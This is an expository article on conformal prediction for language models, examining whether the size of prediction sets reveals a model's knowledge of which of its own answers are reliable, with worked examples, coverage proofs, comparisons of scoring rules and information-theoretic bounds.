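# Prediction set size as a sign of a language model's self-knowledge

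## The argument from set size, and the terms it uses

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers. The set contains the right answer at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90%. The method works with any model that can score candidate answers, and it needs only a modest number of questions with known answers. Researchers have used it on image classifiers, in medical diagnosis, and, since about 2023, on large language models, where they use the number of answers in the set to measure the model's uncertainty. Some also take small sets as evidence that a model can tell which of its own answers to trust.

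Suppose two language models are asked which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, with nitrogen, oxygen, argon and carbon dioxide as the options. Both choose nitrogen, so they score the same on accuracy. But the first model gives the four options probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, while the second gives them 0.42, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.08. With the settings worked through below, conformal prediction gives the first model a set of one option (nitrogen) and the second a set of three (nitrogen, oxygen and argon). Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) motivate *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* with a similar pair of models, which they compare to two students who choose the same exam answer with different degrees of comprehension.

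### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction, which sets some labelled questions aside from the data that trained the model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a procedure that comes down to four steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly a candidate answer fits a question. Higher is worse. The score usually comes from the model's own probabilities.
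2. Take *n* questions with known answers, the calibration set, and compute the score of the right answer to each.
3. Sort these *n* scores from smallest to largest and take the one in place ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the error rate the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, compute the score of every option and keep each option at or below the threshold. These options are the prediction set.

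Suppose there are nine calibration questions and α = 0.2, and let the score be one minus the probability the model assigns to the answer. For the second model above, the right answers to the nine questions have these scores, in order: 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.62, 0.80, 0.93. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.80. On the question about the atmosphere, nitrogen scores 0.58, oxygen 0.72, argon 0.78 and carbon dioxide 0.92, so the set includes the first three and excludes carbon dioxide. The first model needs its own calibration run and will generally get a different threshold. Its options score 0.10, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98, so any threshold from 0.10 to just under 0.95 gives a set containing only nitrogen.

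Coverage is the share of questions whose prediction set contains the right answer. The procedure meets its coverage target of 1 − α on one assumption, that the calibration and test questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. A new question's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the probability that its prediction set contains the right answer is at least 1 − α and, if no two scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). With nine calibration questions and α = 0.2, these bounds are 80% and 90%; with 500 questions, the upper bound is about 80.2%. This probability is an average over draws of calibration and test questions, and it is not guaranteed for any particular question.

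Very small calibration sets also limit how strict the user can be. With nine questions and α = 0.05, the threshold would be the tenth smallest of nine scores, which does not exist, so the only safe course is to keep every option. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) gives around 1,000 samples as a reasonable size for most purposes.

### Two scores

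The worked example uses the probability score, which is one minus the probability the model gives the candidate. The literature on language models usually calls it LAC, for "least ambiguous classifier". The main alternative is the adaptive score, or APS, for "adaptive prediction sets", which is the total probability of all the answers the model ranks at or above the candidate. The two scores for the second model are as follows.

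| Option | Probability | Probability score | Adaptive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Oxygen | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.70 |
| Argon | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.70 + 0.22 = 0.92 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 + 0.08 = 1.00 |

The adaptive score is based on an ideal case in which a model's probabilities are exactly right. Adding options from most to least probable until their total passed 1 − α would then give a set with the desired coverage on every question. Real probabilities are not that good, so calibration replaces 1 − α with a threshold learned from labelled questions. The 0.80 found for the probability score does not apply to the adaptive score, so this threshold needs its own calibration run. Suppose the run gives 0.93 for both models. The second model again keeps three options, and the first, whose adaptive scores are 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00, keeps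 one. With a threshold of 0.96, the first model would have kept oxygen as well.

According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the probability score produces the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups of questions too rarely and easy ones too often. The adaptive score addresses this problem but, as Ye and colleagues note, produces larger sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) uses a randomised form of the adaptive score, which counts only a random fraction of the candidate's own probability, so chance decides whether the option at the boundary is included.

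### How set size became a measure of uncertainty

Average set size was first used to compare conformal predictors. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2016) lists it among ten criteria of efficiency as the "N criterion" (for the number of labels) and credits two earlier papers with introducing it independently. The counterpart for numerical predictions, the length of the predicted interval, was in use by 2012. Researchers had previously tended to report a prediction's "confidence" and "credibility", two figures that do not depend on α, or to check whether the set contained exactly one label.

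With language models, researchers began using set size to describe the model itself. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, ran the procedure with the probability score on LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta. They used 16 subjects from MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions, with α = 0.1, and averaged the results over 100 random splits into calibration and test halves. Sets were large in subjects where the model did badly, such as formal logic and college chemistry, and small in easier ones such as marketing. Within subjects, too, the model's top answer was right more often when the set was small. A year later, Ye and colleagues reported average set size alongside accuracy in a ranking of open models. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) continues the practice, applying Ye and colleagues' method,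 with both scores and the same α, to medical questions.

Zhang and Bates call set size a commonly used heuristic measure of uncertainty whose basis in information theory is poorly understood, and they supply part of that basis. When a classifier gets extra information about each case, its average prediction set should shrink. They prove that the shrinkage lies between two generalised measures of how informative the extra information is about the right answer, up to error terms for the finite calibration set and the model's imperfect probabilities.

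### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

"Uncertainty" is a loose word for what a set size might measure, and three narrower terms are needed.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's top answer is right. A model whose top answer is right on 90 out of 100 questions has an accuracy of 90%, regardless of how confident it was in those answers.

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. (The term is unrelated to the calibration set, which is only used to set the threshold.) In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the example of a model that is always 0.7 confident and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right.

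Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher on the questions the model gets right than on those it gets wrong. The model with the constant 0.7 confidence has none. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the opposite case, a hypothetical person who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person's discrimination is perfect, because a cutoff between the two figures separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Calibration is still very poor, because every answer given with 99% confidence is wrong.

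The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 when confidence separates the two groups completely and 0.5 when confidence is no better than chance. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so raising them all by the same amount does not change it.

Researchers disagree about which of the two properties has been neglected. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, argue that research on uncertainty over the meanings of generated answers has focused on discrimination and neglected calibration. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, think good calibration results have obscured poor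 discrimination. They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence is well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding the least confident answers would also mean withholding 52% of the correct ones. Both groups agree that neither property guarantees the other.

In the sense the argument from set size needs, self-knowledge is discrimination. A model has it to the extent that it has information about which of its own answers are reliable. This does not imply consciousness. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer has the correct figure for its average, but, as Yona and colleagues point out, knowing one's average error rate is different from knowing which answers are wrong. Psychologists make the same distinction, and use "metacognitive sensitivity" to mean how well a subject's confidence separates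 that subject's own right and wrong responses. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, describe the framework behind this concept as separating self-knowledge from ability at the task itself. Their paper uses "calibration" for what most of the literature, and the definitions above, call discrimination.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument from set size runs as follows:

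1. Coverage holds for any nonconformity score, good or bad. It therefore carries no information about the score.
2. At fixed coverage, efficiency depends on the score.
3. A score gives small sets only if it tracks the model's reliability.

Therefore, at fixed coverage, set size reveals a model's self-knowledge.

"Efficiency" in the second premise means how informative the output is at a fixed guarantee. In the simplest case, an efficient system produces small sets. A system that may decline to answer is efficient if it rarely declines, and one that deletes doubtful claims from a longer text is efficient if many claims remain.

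The first premise is a theorem, and textbook treatments state it without qualification. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case in which the scores are pure noise, so the sets are random samples of the possible answers, just large enough to reach the target coverage. Vovk and colleagues likewise begin by noting that all conformal predictors are guaranteed to be valid but differ widely in efficiency.

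The second premise has equally broad support. Campos and colleagues write that efficiency depends on the trained model and on the chosen score. In applied work, *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to select sentences from documents, treats smaller sets at a given coverage as a sign of a more powerful and confident scoring function. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) gives a more formal reason for a similar view: at comparable error rates, smaller sets give a tighter upper bound on how much uncertainty about the answer remains once the question is known.

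The third premise brings in the model's reliability, and its appeal is easiest to see in how a confident mistake affects the threshold. Suppose that, on the calibration question that scored 0.47, the model had instead put 0.97 on a wrong option and only 0.02 on the right one. That score would rise to 0.98, and the eighth smallest of the nine scores, which sets the threshold, would rise from 0.80 to 0.93. Carbon dioxide, with a score of 0.92, would then return to the set for the atmosphere question, even though the model answered that question correctly.

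Many other measures of uncertainty have no such penalty. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, argue that the mainstream methods for language models measure only how consistent a model is with itself, so a model that always repeats the same falsehood is rated as certain. They propose tying uncertainty to labels of correctness. Split conformal prediction does this in its second step, which uses the scores of known right answers to set the threshold, so a small set can seem to show that the model's confidence is justified.

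In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and average set size for 18 models that take both images and text, using six collections of multiple-choice questions. The more accurate models had smaller sets, from which the researchers infer that "models that know more also know better what they don't know".

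## Why coverage says nothing about the quality of the scores

The first premise of the argument has a short proof. We go through it step by step because most exceptions to the premise are cases where one of the steps fails.

### The proof

The right answer to each of *n* calibration questions has a score. So does the right answer to a single test question, although in practice nobody knows what that answer is. The proof concerns where the test answer's score falls among the others.

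1. One scoring rule produces all *n* + 1 scores. If the questions are exchangeable, the scores are too, so every ordering of them is equally probable.
2. If no two scores tie, the test score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The probability that it is one of the *k* smallest is *k*/(*n* + 1).
3. The threshold is the *k*th smallest calibration score, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉. A test score below the threshold has at most *k* − 1 calibration scores beneath it, so it is one of the *k* smallest of the whole group. A test score above the threshold has at least *k* beneath it, so it is not.
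4. The prediction set contains every option that scores at or below the threshold. It therefore contains the right answer with probability *k*/(*n* + 1).

Rounding up adds less than 1 to (*n* + 1)(1 − α), so coverage lies between the bounds stated earlier, 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). With nine calibration questions and α = 0.2, *k* is 8 and coverage is exactly 80%. With 500 questions, coverage is 401/501, or 80.04%.

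These steps don't depend on the language model. A better model gives lower scores to right answers on both calibration and test questions, so the threshold falls too and the ranks stay the same. The proof only requires a scoring rule that treats all *n* + 1 questions the same way. A model trained on the calibration questions but not the test questions would break this condition, because its calibration scores, and therefore the threshold, would be too low.

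*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that if the questions are independent draws and no scores tie, coverage varies from one calibration set to another according to a distribution that depends only on *n* and α, not on the model. With 1,000 calibration questions and α = 0.1, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. Ye and colleagues used 5,000 questions for calibration and 5,000 for testing, which gives coverage a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. The lowest coverage in their main multiple-choice comparison, 89.56%, is well within the range expected by chance.

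Experiments with models of different strengths fit the theorem. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. At a permitted error rate of 10%, their prediction sets left out the right answer on 8.4% to 9.0% of questions.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when scores tie, coverage can exceed the usual maximum by as much as the probability that the test score equals one of the calibration scores. But this excess doesn't show how good the scores are either. Suppose one scoring rule gives 0 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one. The threshold is 0, so each set contains only the right answer and coverage is 100%. A second rule gives 0.5 to every option. The threshold is 0.5, so each set contains all the options and coverage is again 100%.

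### Pure noise

Suppose the score is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for every option of every question. With α = 0.1 and many calibration questions, the threshold will be close to 0.9. Each option then has about a 90% chance of entering the set, whether it is right or wrong. Coverage is therefore about 90%, and the set for a four-option question contains about 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 options on average.

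The random-score baseline is the average set size that random scores would produce, which is (1 − α) times the number of options. With six options and α = 0.1, it is 5.4. A system whose sets average this size has met its coverage target without using any information about the questions.

A score can also be worse than noise. Suppose the scores of right answers are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and those of wrong answers between 0 and 0.5. The threshold is then about 0.95, so every wrong option enters the set and the right one enters 90% of the time, for an average size of 3.9. If the two ranges are swapped, the threshold is about 0.45 and coverage is still 90%, but no wrong option ever enters, so the average size is 0.9 and one set in ten is empty.

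Angelopoulos and Bates conclude that the coverage guarantee always holds, but that the usefulness of the sets depends primarily on the score, because it incorporates almost everything known about the problem, including the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the upper bound on coverage does not limit the size of the sets. If the model is poor, the sets will be large enough to make up for its errors.

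### Coverage within groups

The guarantee is only an average, so it can hold even when the sets fail for an entire group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage.

In a milder and more realistic case, half the questions in a test are about history and half are about mathematics. A model's probability score gives 98% coverage on history and 82% on mathematics, which averages to the guaranteed 90%. Another score computed from the same model might give 90% on both. Coverage within a subject therefore depends on the score, so the first premise does not apply to it.

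Equal coverage across subjects does not show that a score is good. Random scores contain no information about the answers, yet they also give 90% coverage on both history and mathematics, because they do not depend on the subject. Unequal coverage is still evidence of a fault, since it means that right answers in one subject score badly too often.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a method can guarantee 90% coverage on every individual question, whatever the data, only if its prediction sets are uninformative. Their theorem applies when questions vary so much that no particular one has a positive probability of turning up again. A method with such a guarantee must include each possible answer to every question, however absurd, with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the guarantee must hold even if the data contain, very rarely, one question with an unexpected answer. The calibration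 set will almost certainly not include that question, so the method cannot learn the answer and must allow for it anyway. With four options and α = 0.1, the average set must therefore contain at least 3.6 options, which is the random-score baseline.

A weaker guarantee is possible if the user fixes the groups in advance and computes a separate threshold for each from that group's calibration questions. The proof then applies within each group, so coverage there is again the same for good and bad scores. At α = 0.1, each group needs at least nine calibration questions, or its prediction sets must include every option.

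### Coverage among small sets

A user who trusts the small sets and sends the rest to a human is also choosing a group, but this choice depends on the scores themselves, so ordinary calibration does not guarantee coverage within the group. This is clearest when the scores are noise. With four options and α = 0.1, the sets are then distributed as follows.

| Set size | Share of questions | Coverage at this size |
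|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.36% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.86% | 50% |
| 3 | 29.16% | 75% |
| 4 | 65.61% | 100% |

Overall coverage is 90%, but a user who accepted only the one-option sets would be wrong three times out of four.

Real models are far better than this, but the same mechanism applies to them. A set with all four options always contains the right answer, so the errors that the guarantee allows must all fall on smaller sets. A one-option set usually arises when the model has put nearly all its probability on one answer. If that answer is wrong, the right one has almost no probability and is left out of the set.

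How far coverage drops for one-option sets depends on the score. A one-option set contains the right answer exactly when the model's top answer is right, so coverage for these sets equals the model's accuracy on them. Ye and colleagues report that, with a coverage target of 90%, this accuracy for InternLM-7B, an open model, on MMLU questions was 80.4% with the probability score and 92.7% with the adaptive score.

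In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) explain the problem as a loss of exchangeability, because the test cases have passed through a selection and the calibration cases have not. Their solution is to calibrate each selected case only against those calibration cases that would have passed the same selection in its place. They cite an earlier analysis of drug-discovery data in which α was 0.01, yet more than 30% of the sets containing only the label "active" missed the true outcome. This is possible with an overall error rate of 1% if such sets are rare. For example, if they make up 3% of all cases, a 30% error rate among them adds only 0.9 percentage points to the total.

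To expose such failures, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend sorting the test questions by set size, measuring coverage in each group, and reporting the lowest figure. Unlike average coverage, this figure gives information about the score. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, two models answered medical exam questions with a permitted error rate of 30%. Under each of three scores, the overall error rate was between 22% and 25%, within the limit, but the error rate stratified by set size was between 31% and 33%, just above it.

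### When the right answer is not a candidate

Step 4 of the proof assumes that the right answer is among the options, which is always true in a multiple-choice test. When a model answers in its own words, researchers usually have to create the list of options by sampling several answers from the model. If none of the samples is right, no threshold can put the right answer into the set.

Ye and colleagues ran this version on 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Each model produced 20 answers per question, and the nonconformity score was perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the model. They counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly, and they set the coverage target at 90%.

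| Model | Accuracy | Average set size (maximum 20) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B | 76% | 2.6 | 88.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 72% | 2.4 | 83.9% |
| Qwen-14B | 67% | 3.8 | 82.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 65% | 3.1 | 78.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 59% | 5.0 | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 58% | 6.1 | 78.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 56% | 6.3 | 76.5% |

No model reached the target coverage, and the models rank in the same order by coverage as by accuracy, except for Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Coverage is therefore quite informative about the model here. The differences in coverage also make it unfair to compare set sizes directly. Llama-2-13B has smaller sets than Qwen-72B, but its sets miss the right answer on 16% of questions, compared with 11% for Qwen-72B, so they may be smaller partly because they leave out right answers.

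*Beyond Surface Statistics* derives the lowest error rate that such a system can aim for. A calibration question with no right answer among its samples gets an infinite score. The minimum error rate is the number of these questions divided by *n* + 1, where *n* is the total number of calibration questions. If 75 out of 499 calibration questions have no right sample, the minimum is 75/500, or 15%, so the system can't guarantee 90% coverage. Setting that target makes the threshold infinite, so the system keeps every sample and still fails on the questions where all of them are wrong.

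Dropping the 75 questions from the calibration set would give a finite threshold, but the guarantee would then apply only to questions for which the model can produce a right answer, and nobody can identify those at test time. The paper therefore keeps all 75. The minimum can change with the number of samples, how the model generates them, and the rule for treating differently worded answers as the same. These factors have little to do with self-knowledge, because a model that finds the right answer once in 20 attempts keeps the minimum down even if it cannot tell which of the 20 is right.

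Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues restore the guarantee in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* by adding an "everything else" label to the list of candidates. A set with this label covers every answer the model did not produce, so any coverage target is attainable. Their method estimates the probability that the right answer is still unseen, and uses the estimate to decide when to add the label and when to stop sampling.

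Using the "everything else" label produces some sets that give the user almost no information. Suppose the samples include a right answer on 70% of questions and the target is 90%. The method must then add the label on at least 20% of all questions, and on more if it sometimes adds it where it is not needed. Noorani and colleagues therefore judge a method first by how rarely it uses the label and then by how few ordinary answers its sets contain. Here too, any score can reach the target coverage, and scores differ in how efficiently they do so.

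### When the test questions are different

The first step of the proof requires exchangeable questions, but a deployed system may receive questions unlike those in its calibration set. The model in the earlier example has 98% coverage on history and 82% on mathematics. If its users ask nine mathematics questions for every history question, but the threshold was set on an even mix, coverage falls to 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 82% = 83.6%. Both the score with 90% coverage on each subject and a score of pure noise would keep 90% coverage.

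Angelopoulos and Bates show that, with ordinary, unweighted calibration, coverage can fall below the target by at most about twice the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The limit does not depend on the model or the score. It is also very loose. In the example, the distance is 0.4, so the limit allows a loss of 80 percentage points, but the actual loss is 6.4. How much coverage a system actually loses within the limit depends on its score.

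If the user knows how the mix of questions has changed, weighting the calibration questions to match can restore the guarantee. In the example, each mathematics question in the calibration set would get a weight of 1.8 and each history question a weight of 0.2. With language models, the change is rarely this easy to identify. *Beyond Surface Statistics* points out that similar wording is often a poor guide to whether a model will be equally reliable on two prompts.

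The same paper calibrated on one MMLU-Pro subject and tested on another, changing the score but keeping the same sampled answers and conformal procedure. Averaged over five models, the prediction sets missed the right answer on 14.4% of questions with one recent score and 11.9% with a score drawn partly from the models' hidden layers. If the calibration and test questions had been exchangeable, changing the score could not have produced a lasting difference like this, except through ties.

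### The premise that survives

The first premise therefore needs some conditions. If the calibration and test questions are exchangeable, the right answer is always among the candidates, and scores do not tie, then average coverage for a given target is the same for every score and does not measure the score's quality. Multiple-choice tests with a random split into calibration and test questions come close to meeting these conditions. For sampled answers or a new mix of questions, equal targets do not ensure equal coverage, so comparing set sizes also requires checking the coverage each system achieves.

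## What a small average set rewards

At equal coverage, some scores give smaller sets than others, and the second and third premises of the argument concern why. Statisticians have worked out that the average set is smallest when the score ranks every option of every question by the true probability that the option is right.

### Buying coverage one option at a time

Suppose a test has two equally common questions, each with options A, B and C. The true probabilities of the options are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 on the first question and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the second. Such probabilities make sense when a question doesn't give enough information to determine the answer, for example when it lists a patient's symptoms and the options are diagnoses.

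Adding an option to a question's set makes the set larger by one and raises coverage on that question by the option's probability. Each question makes up half the test, so every added option raises the average size by 0.5 and overall coverage by half the option's probability. Since every option adds the same amount to the average size, the way to reach a coverage target with the smallest average size is to add the most probable options first, whichever question they belong to.

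| Option added | Probability | Coverage so far | Average size so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, A | 0.9 | 45% | 0.5 |
| Second question, A | 0.5 | 70% | 1.0 |
| Second question, B | 0.3 | 85% | 1.5 |
| Second question, C | 0.2 | 95% | 2.0 |
| First question, B | 0.05 | 97.5% | 2.5 |
| First question, C | 0.05 | 100% | 3.0 |

At 85% coverage, the best sets therefore contain one option for the first question and two for the second, an average of 1.5. These three options each have a probability of 0.3 or more. Any other sets with the same coverage would have to replace at least part of them with options of 0.2 or less, so they would be larger on average.

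If both questions get the set {A, B}, coverage is 87.5% and the average size is 2. The best sets can have the same coverage at an average size of 1.625, with C added to the second question's set one time in four.

This reasoning is a special case of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the statistical test that rejects a false hypothesis most often for a given rate of rejecting a true one. Vovk and colleagues apply it by treating the exclusion of an option as the rejection of the hypothesis that the option comes from the distribution of right answers. The alternative hypothesis is that the option comes from a random draw over all the options. Making the average set as small as possible means excluding as many random options as possible while excluding only a share α of the right answers. By the lemma, the options to exclude are those with the lowest true probabilities.

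### The optimality theorem

The theorem of Vovk and colleagues applies to an ideal case with unlimited data, where the true probabilities are known. A score gives the smallest average set at every coverage level if and only if it ranks less probable options as worse, even when the options belong to different questions. Options with equal probabilities can go in any order. The same scores also minimise the average number of wrong options in a set, because this number is the average size minus the coverage. Six of the ten efficiency criteria in the paper have different optimal scores when there are more than two options.

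Vovk and colleagues liken the passing criteria to proper scoring rules, which are used to grade probability forecasts. Under a proper rule, forecasters get the best expected grade by reporting the probabilities they believe. Average set size has a similar merit, since no score can produce a smaller average set than the true probabilities do.

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) prove an equivalent result in classification theory in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*. They call average set size "ambiguity" and show that the least ambiguous sets contain every option whose true probability is at or above a cutoff that is the same for all questions. The probability score, LAC, is named after this work and uses the model's probabilities in place of the true ones.

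The sets with the smallest average size do not always reflect how hard each question is. Suppose the answer is certain for nine questions in ten, and the tenth is an even guess among four options. At 90% coverage, the average is smallest when the sets contain one option for each of the nine questions and none for the tenth, so the most uncertain question gets the smallest set. To avoid empty sets, Sadinle and colleagues propose either filling them with an ordinary classifier's answer or gradually lowering the cutoffs until no set is empty.

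The best sets can also leave out rare answers. Sadinle and colleagues give an example with two classes, one making up 95% of cases. A single measurement, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averages −1 in the common class and 1 in the rare one. With a cutoff of 0.5, every set contains one label and total coverage is about 96%, but coverage is over 99% for the common class and only 32% for the rare one.

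### Only the order of the scores matters

A score can be optimal without being calibrated, because conformal prediction compares an option's score with the scores of other answers and so uses only their order. In the two-question example, squaring the true probabilities would turn 0.9 into 0.81, 0.5 into 0.25 and 0.3 into 0.09. These numbers are badly wrong as statements of confidence, but they keep the options in the same order, so the sets are the same at every coverage target.

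Good calibration, in turn, does not ensure small sets. Consider a forecaster who gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.175 and 0.125 on both questions. Over the whole test these figures are exactly right, since A is correct 70% of the time, B 17.5% and C 12.5%. But they do not distinguish the easy question from the hard one. To reach 85% coverage, the forecaster must include A every time and B six times out of seven, whichever question comes up, for an average size of 1.86. This is the rank-only baseline, the set size obtained by giving every question the same number of top-ranked options and ignoring confidence. (Where the number is not whole, chance decides who gets the extra option.)

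A third forecaster is more confident on the harder question. It gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on the first question and 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 on the second. A is still the top answer to both, so accuracy remains 70%. But B and C on the first question, which are almost always wrong, now rank above B on the second. At 85% coverage, the average set size is 2.33.

These forecasters all choose the same answers, but their average set sizes are 1.5, 1.86 and 2.33. The differences come only from how well each forecaster's confidence matches the difficulty of each question, which supports the third premise to some extent.

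In *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024) point out that the probability score gives the smallest expected sets if the predicted probabilities are correct. They note that in practice the probabilities are not correct, so this guarantee no longer holds, but that the sets are still small. Having the options in the correct order would be enough to restore the guarantee, but this condition is also demanding, because the order must be correct across questions as well as within them.

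Dhillon and colleagues also derive the expected size of the prediction set for any number of calibration questions. An option enters the set if few enough calibration scores are better than its own, and if the questions are independent, the number of better scores follows a binomial distribution. For example, at α = 0.2, an option that scores worse than 90% of right answers would never enter the set with unlimited calibration data, but with nine calibration questions it enters about 23% of the time. Average size therefore depends partly on the number of calibration questions.

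### What set size implies about entropy

The optimality theorem identifies the best score, but real scores fall short of it by an unknown amount. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (Correia, Massoli and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about conditional entropy that holds for any score. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the right answer remains, on average, to someone who knows the question and the true probabilities. One bit of entropy is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

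A simple bound on the uncertainty about the right answer comes from identifying that answer in two stages. The first is to find out whether the answer is in the prediction set, which resolves at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty when the error rate is 10%. The second is to find out which option it is. If the answer is in the set, the remaining uncertainty is at most the logarithm of the set's size, which is 0 bits for one option and 1 bit for two. If it is not, the remaining uncertainty is at most the logarithm of the total number of options. With four options this is 2 bits, but it applies only 10% of the time, so it adds at most 0.2 bits to the average.

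If every set has one option, the entropy is at most 0.67 bits, and if every set has two, it is at most 1.67 bits. With three options per set, the bound is 2.25 bits, which is useless because the entropy of four options can never exceed 2 bits.

The bound proves that the questions leave little uncertainty about their answers when the sets are small and coverage is good. Large sets may come from a bad score, so they prove nothing about the questions. *Beyond Surface Statistics* relies on the bound only as an interpretation when it treats small sets as a sign of a better score. That caution is justified, because the entropy of the answers given the questions is the same whichever score one uses.

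Correia and colleagues also show a version of the bound that is closer to self-knowledge. If the sets depend only on the model's output, the same limit applies to the uncertainty that remains once the output is known. Small sets then prove that the output contains a lot of information about the right answer. Large sets do not prove that it contains little, because the worse-than-noise score described earlier gave very large sets even though it separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, in reverse.

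Correia and colleagues also tested the effect of giving a classifier extra information. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, with a coverage target of 99%. Giving the classifier each image's broader group, one of 20, reduced the average set from 19.7 labels to 10.3 and raised accuracy from 72% to 79%.

### A price for each miss

Zhang and Bates go further than an upper bound and account for the whole of the average set size. They start from a loss, a number saying how bad a set is:

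loss = |Γ| + (1/λ) · 1(miss)

Here |Γ| is the number of options in the set, and 1(miss) is 1 if the set leaves out the right answer and 0 otherwise. λ, which is between 0 and 1, determines how bad a miss is relative to an extra option. With λ = 0.2, a miss is as bad as five extra options.

Adding an option with probability *p* increases the set's size by one and reduces the expected penalty for a miss by *p*/λ. This is worth doing when *p* is at least λ, so the best set contains every option with a true probability of λ or more. Conformal prediction with the probability score builds sets in the same way, using the model's probabilities and a cutoff found by calibration. For instance, a score threshold of 0.80 is a probability cutoff of λ = 0.20.

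Zhang and Bates then define two quantities. The first is conformal entropy, H, the lowest average loss achievable with the true probabilities. Including an option in a set adds 1 to the loss, and leaving it out adds *p*/λ. The best sets take the smaller amount for each option. H is the sum of these smaller amounts over the options, averaged over the questions.

The second quantity is conformal divergence, D, the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero if the model's sets are as good as the best ones at that cutoff, even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

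The average loss of the model's sets is thus H + D. By the definition of the loss, it is also the average size plus ε/λ, where ε is the miss rate, the share of questions whose set leaves out the right answer. Setting the two equal gives

average size = H + D − ε/λ

Zhang and Bates use this identity as a step in their proofs. It holds exactly, for any model, once calibration has fixed the cutoff.

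In the two-question example, the best sets at 85% coverage have a cutoff of 0.3. H is 1.33 on the first question and 2.67 on the second, so it averages 2. D is zero and ε/λ is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5, which gives the correct average size of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

If the forecaster with the same probabilities on both questions uses a cutoff of 0.175, every set contains A and B. The miss rate is 12.5%, H is 2.29 and ε/λ is 0.71. D is 0.43, mostly because the sets include B in the first question, where its true probability is only 0.05. The average size is 2.29 + 0.43 − 0.71, or 2 allowing for rounding.

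H depends on the cutoff, so it differs between these two cases even though the questions are the same. Calibration gives each model its own cutoff, so we generally cannot subtract a shared "difficulty of the test" from two models' set sizes and attribute the rest to the models.

### How much extra information shrinks the sets

H and D make it possible to state the main theorem of Zhang and Bates, which limits how much a classifier's sets shrink when it gets extra information. Let the subscript 1 stand for the situation before the extra information and 2 for the situation after it. Let I be the amount by which the information reduces H, measured at the cutoff in question. The reduction in average set size then lies between these limits:

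I₂ − D₂ + (ε₂ − ε₁)/λ₂ ≤ reduction ≤ I₁ + D₁ + (ε₂ − ε₁)/λ₁

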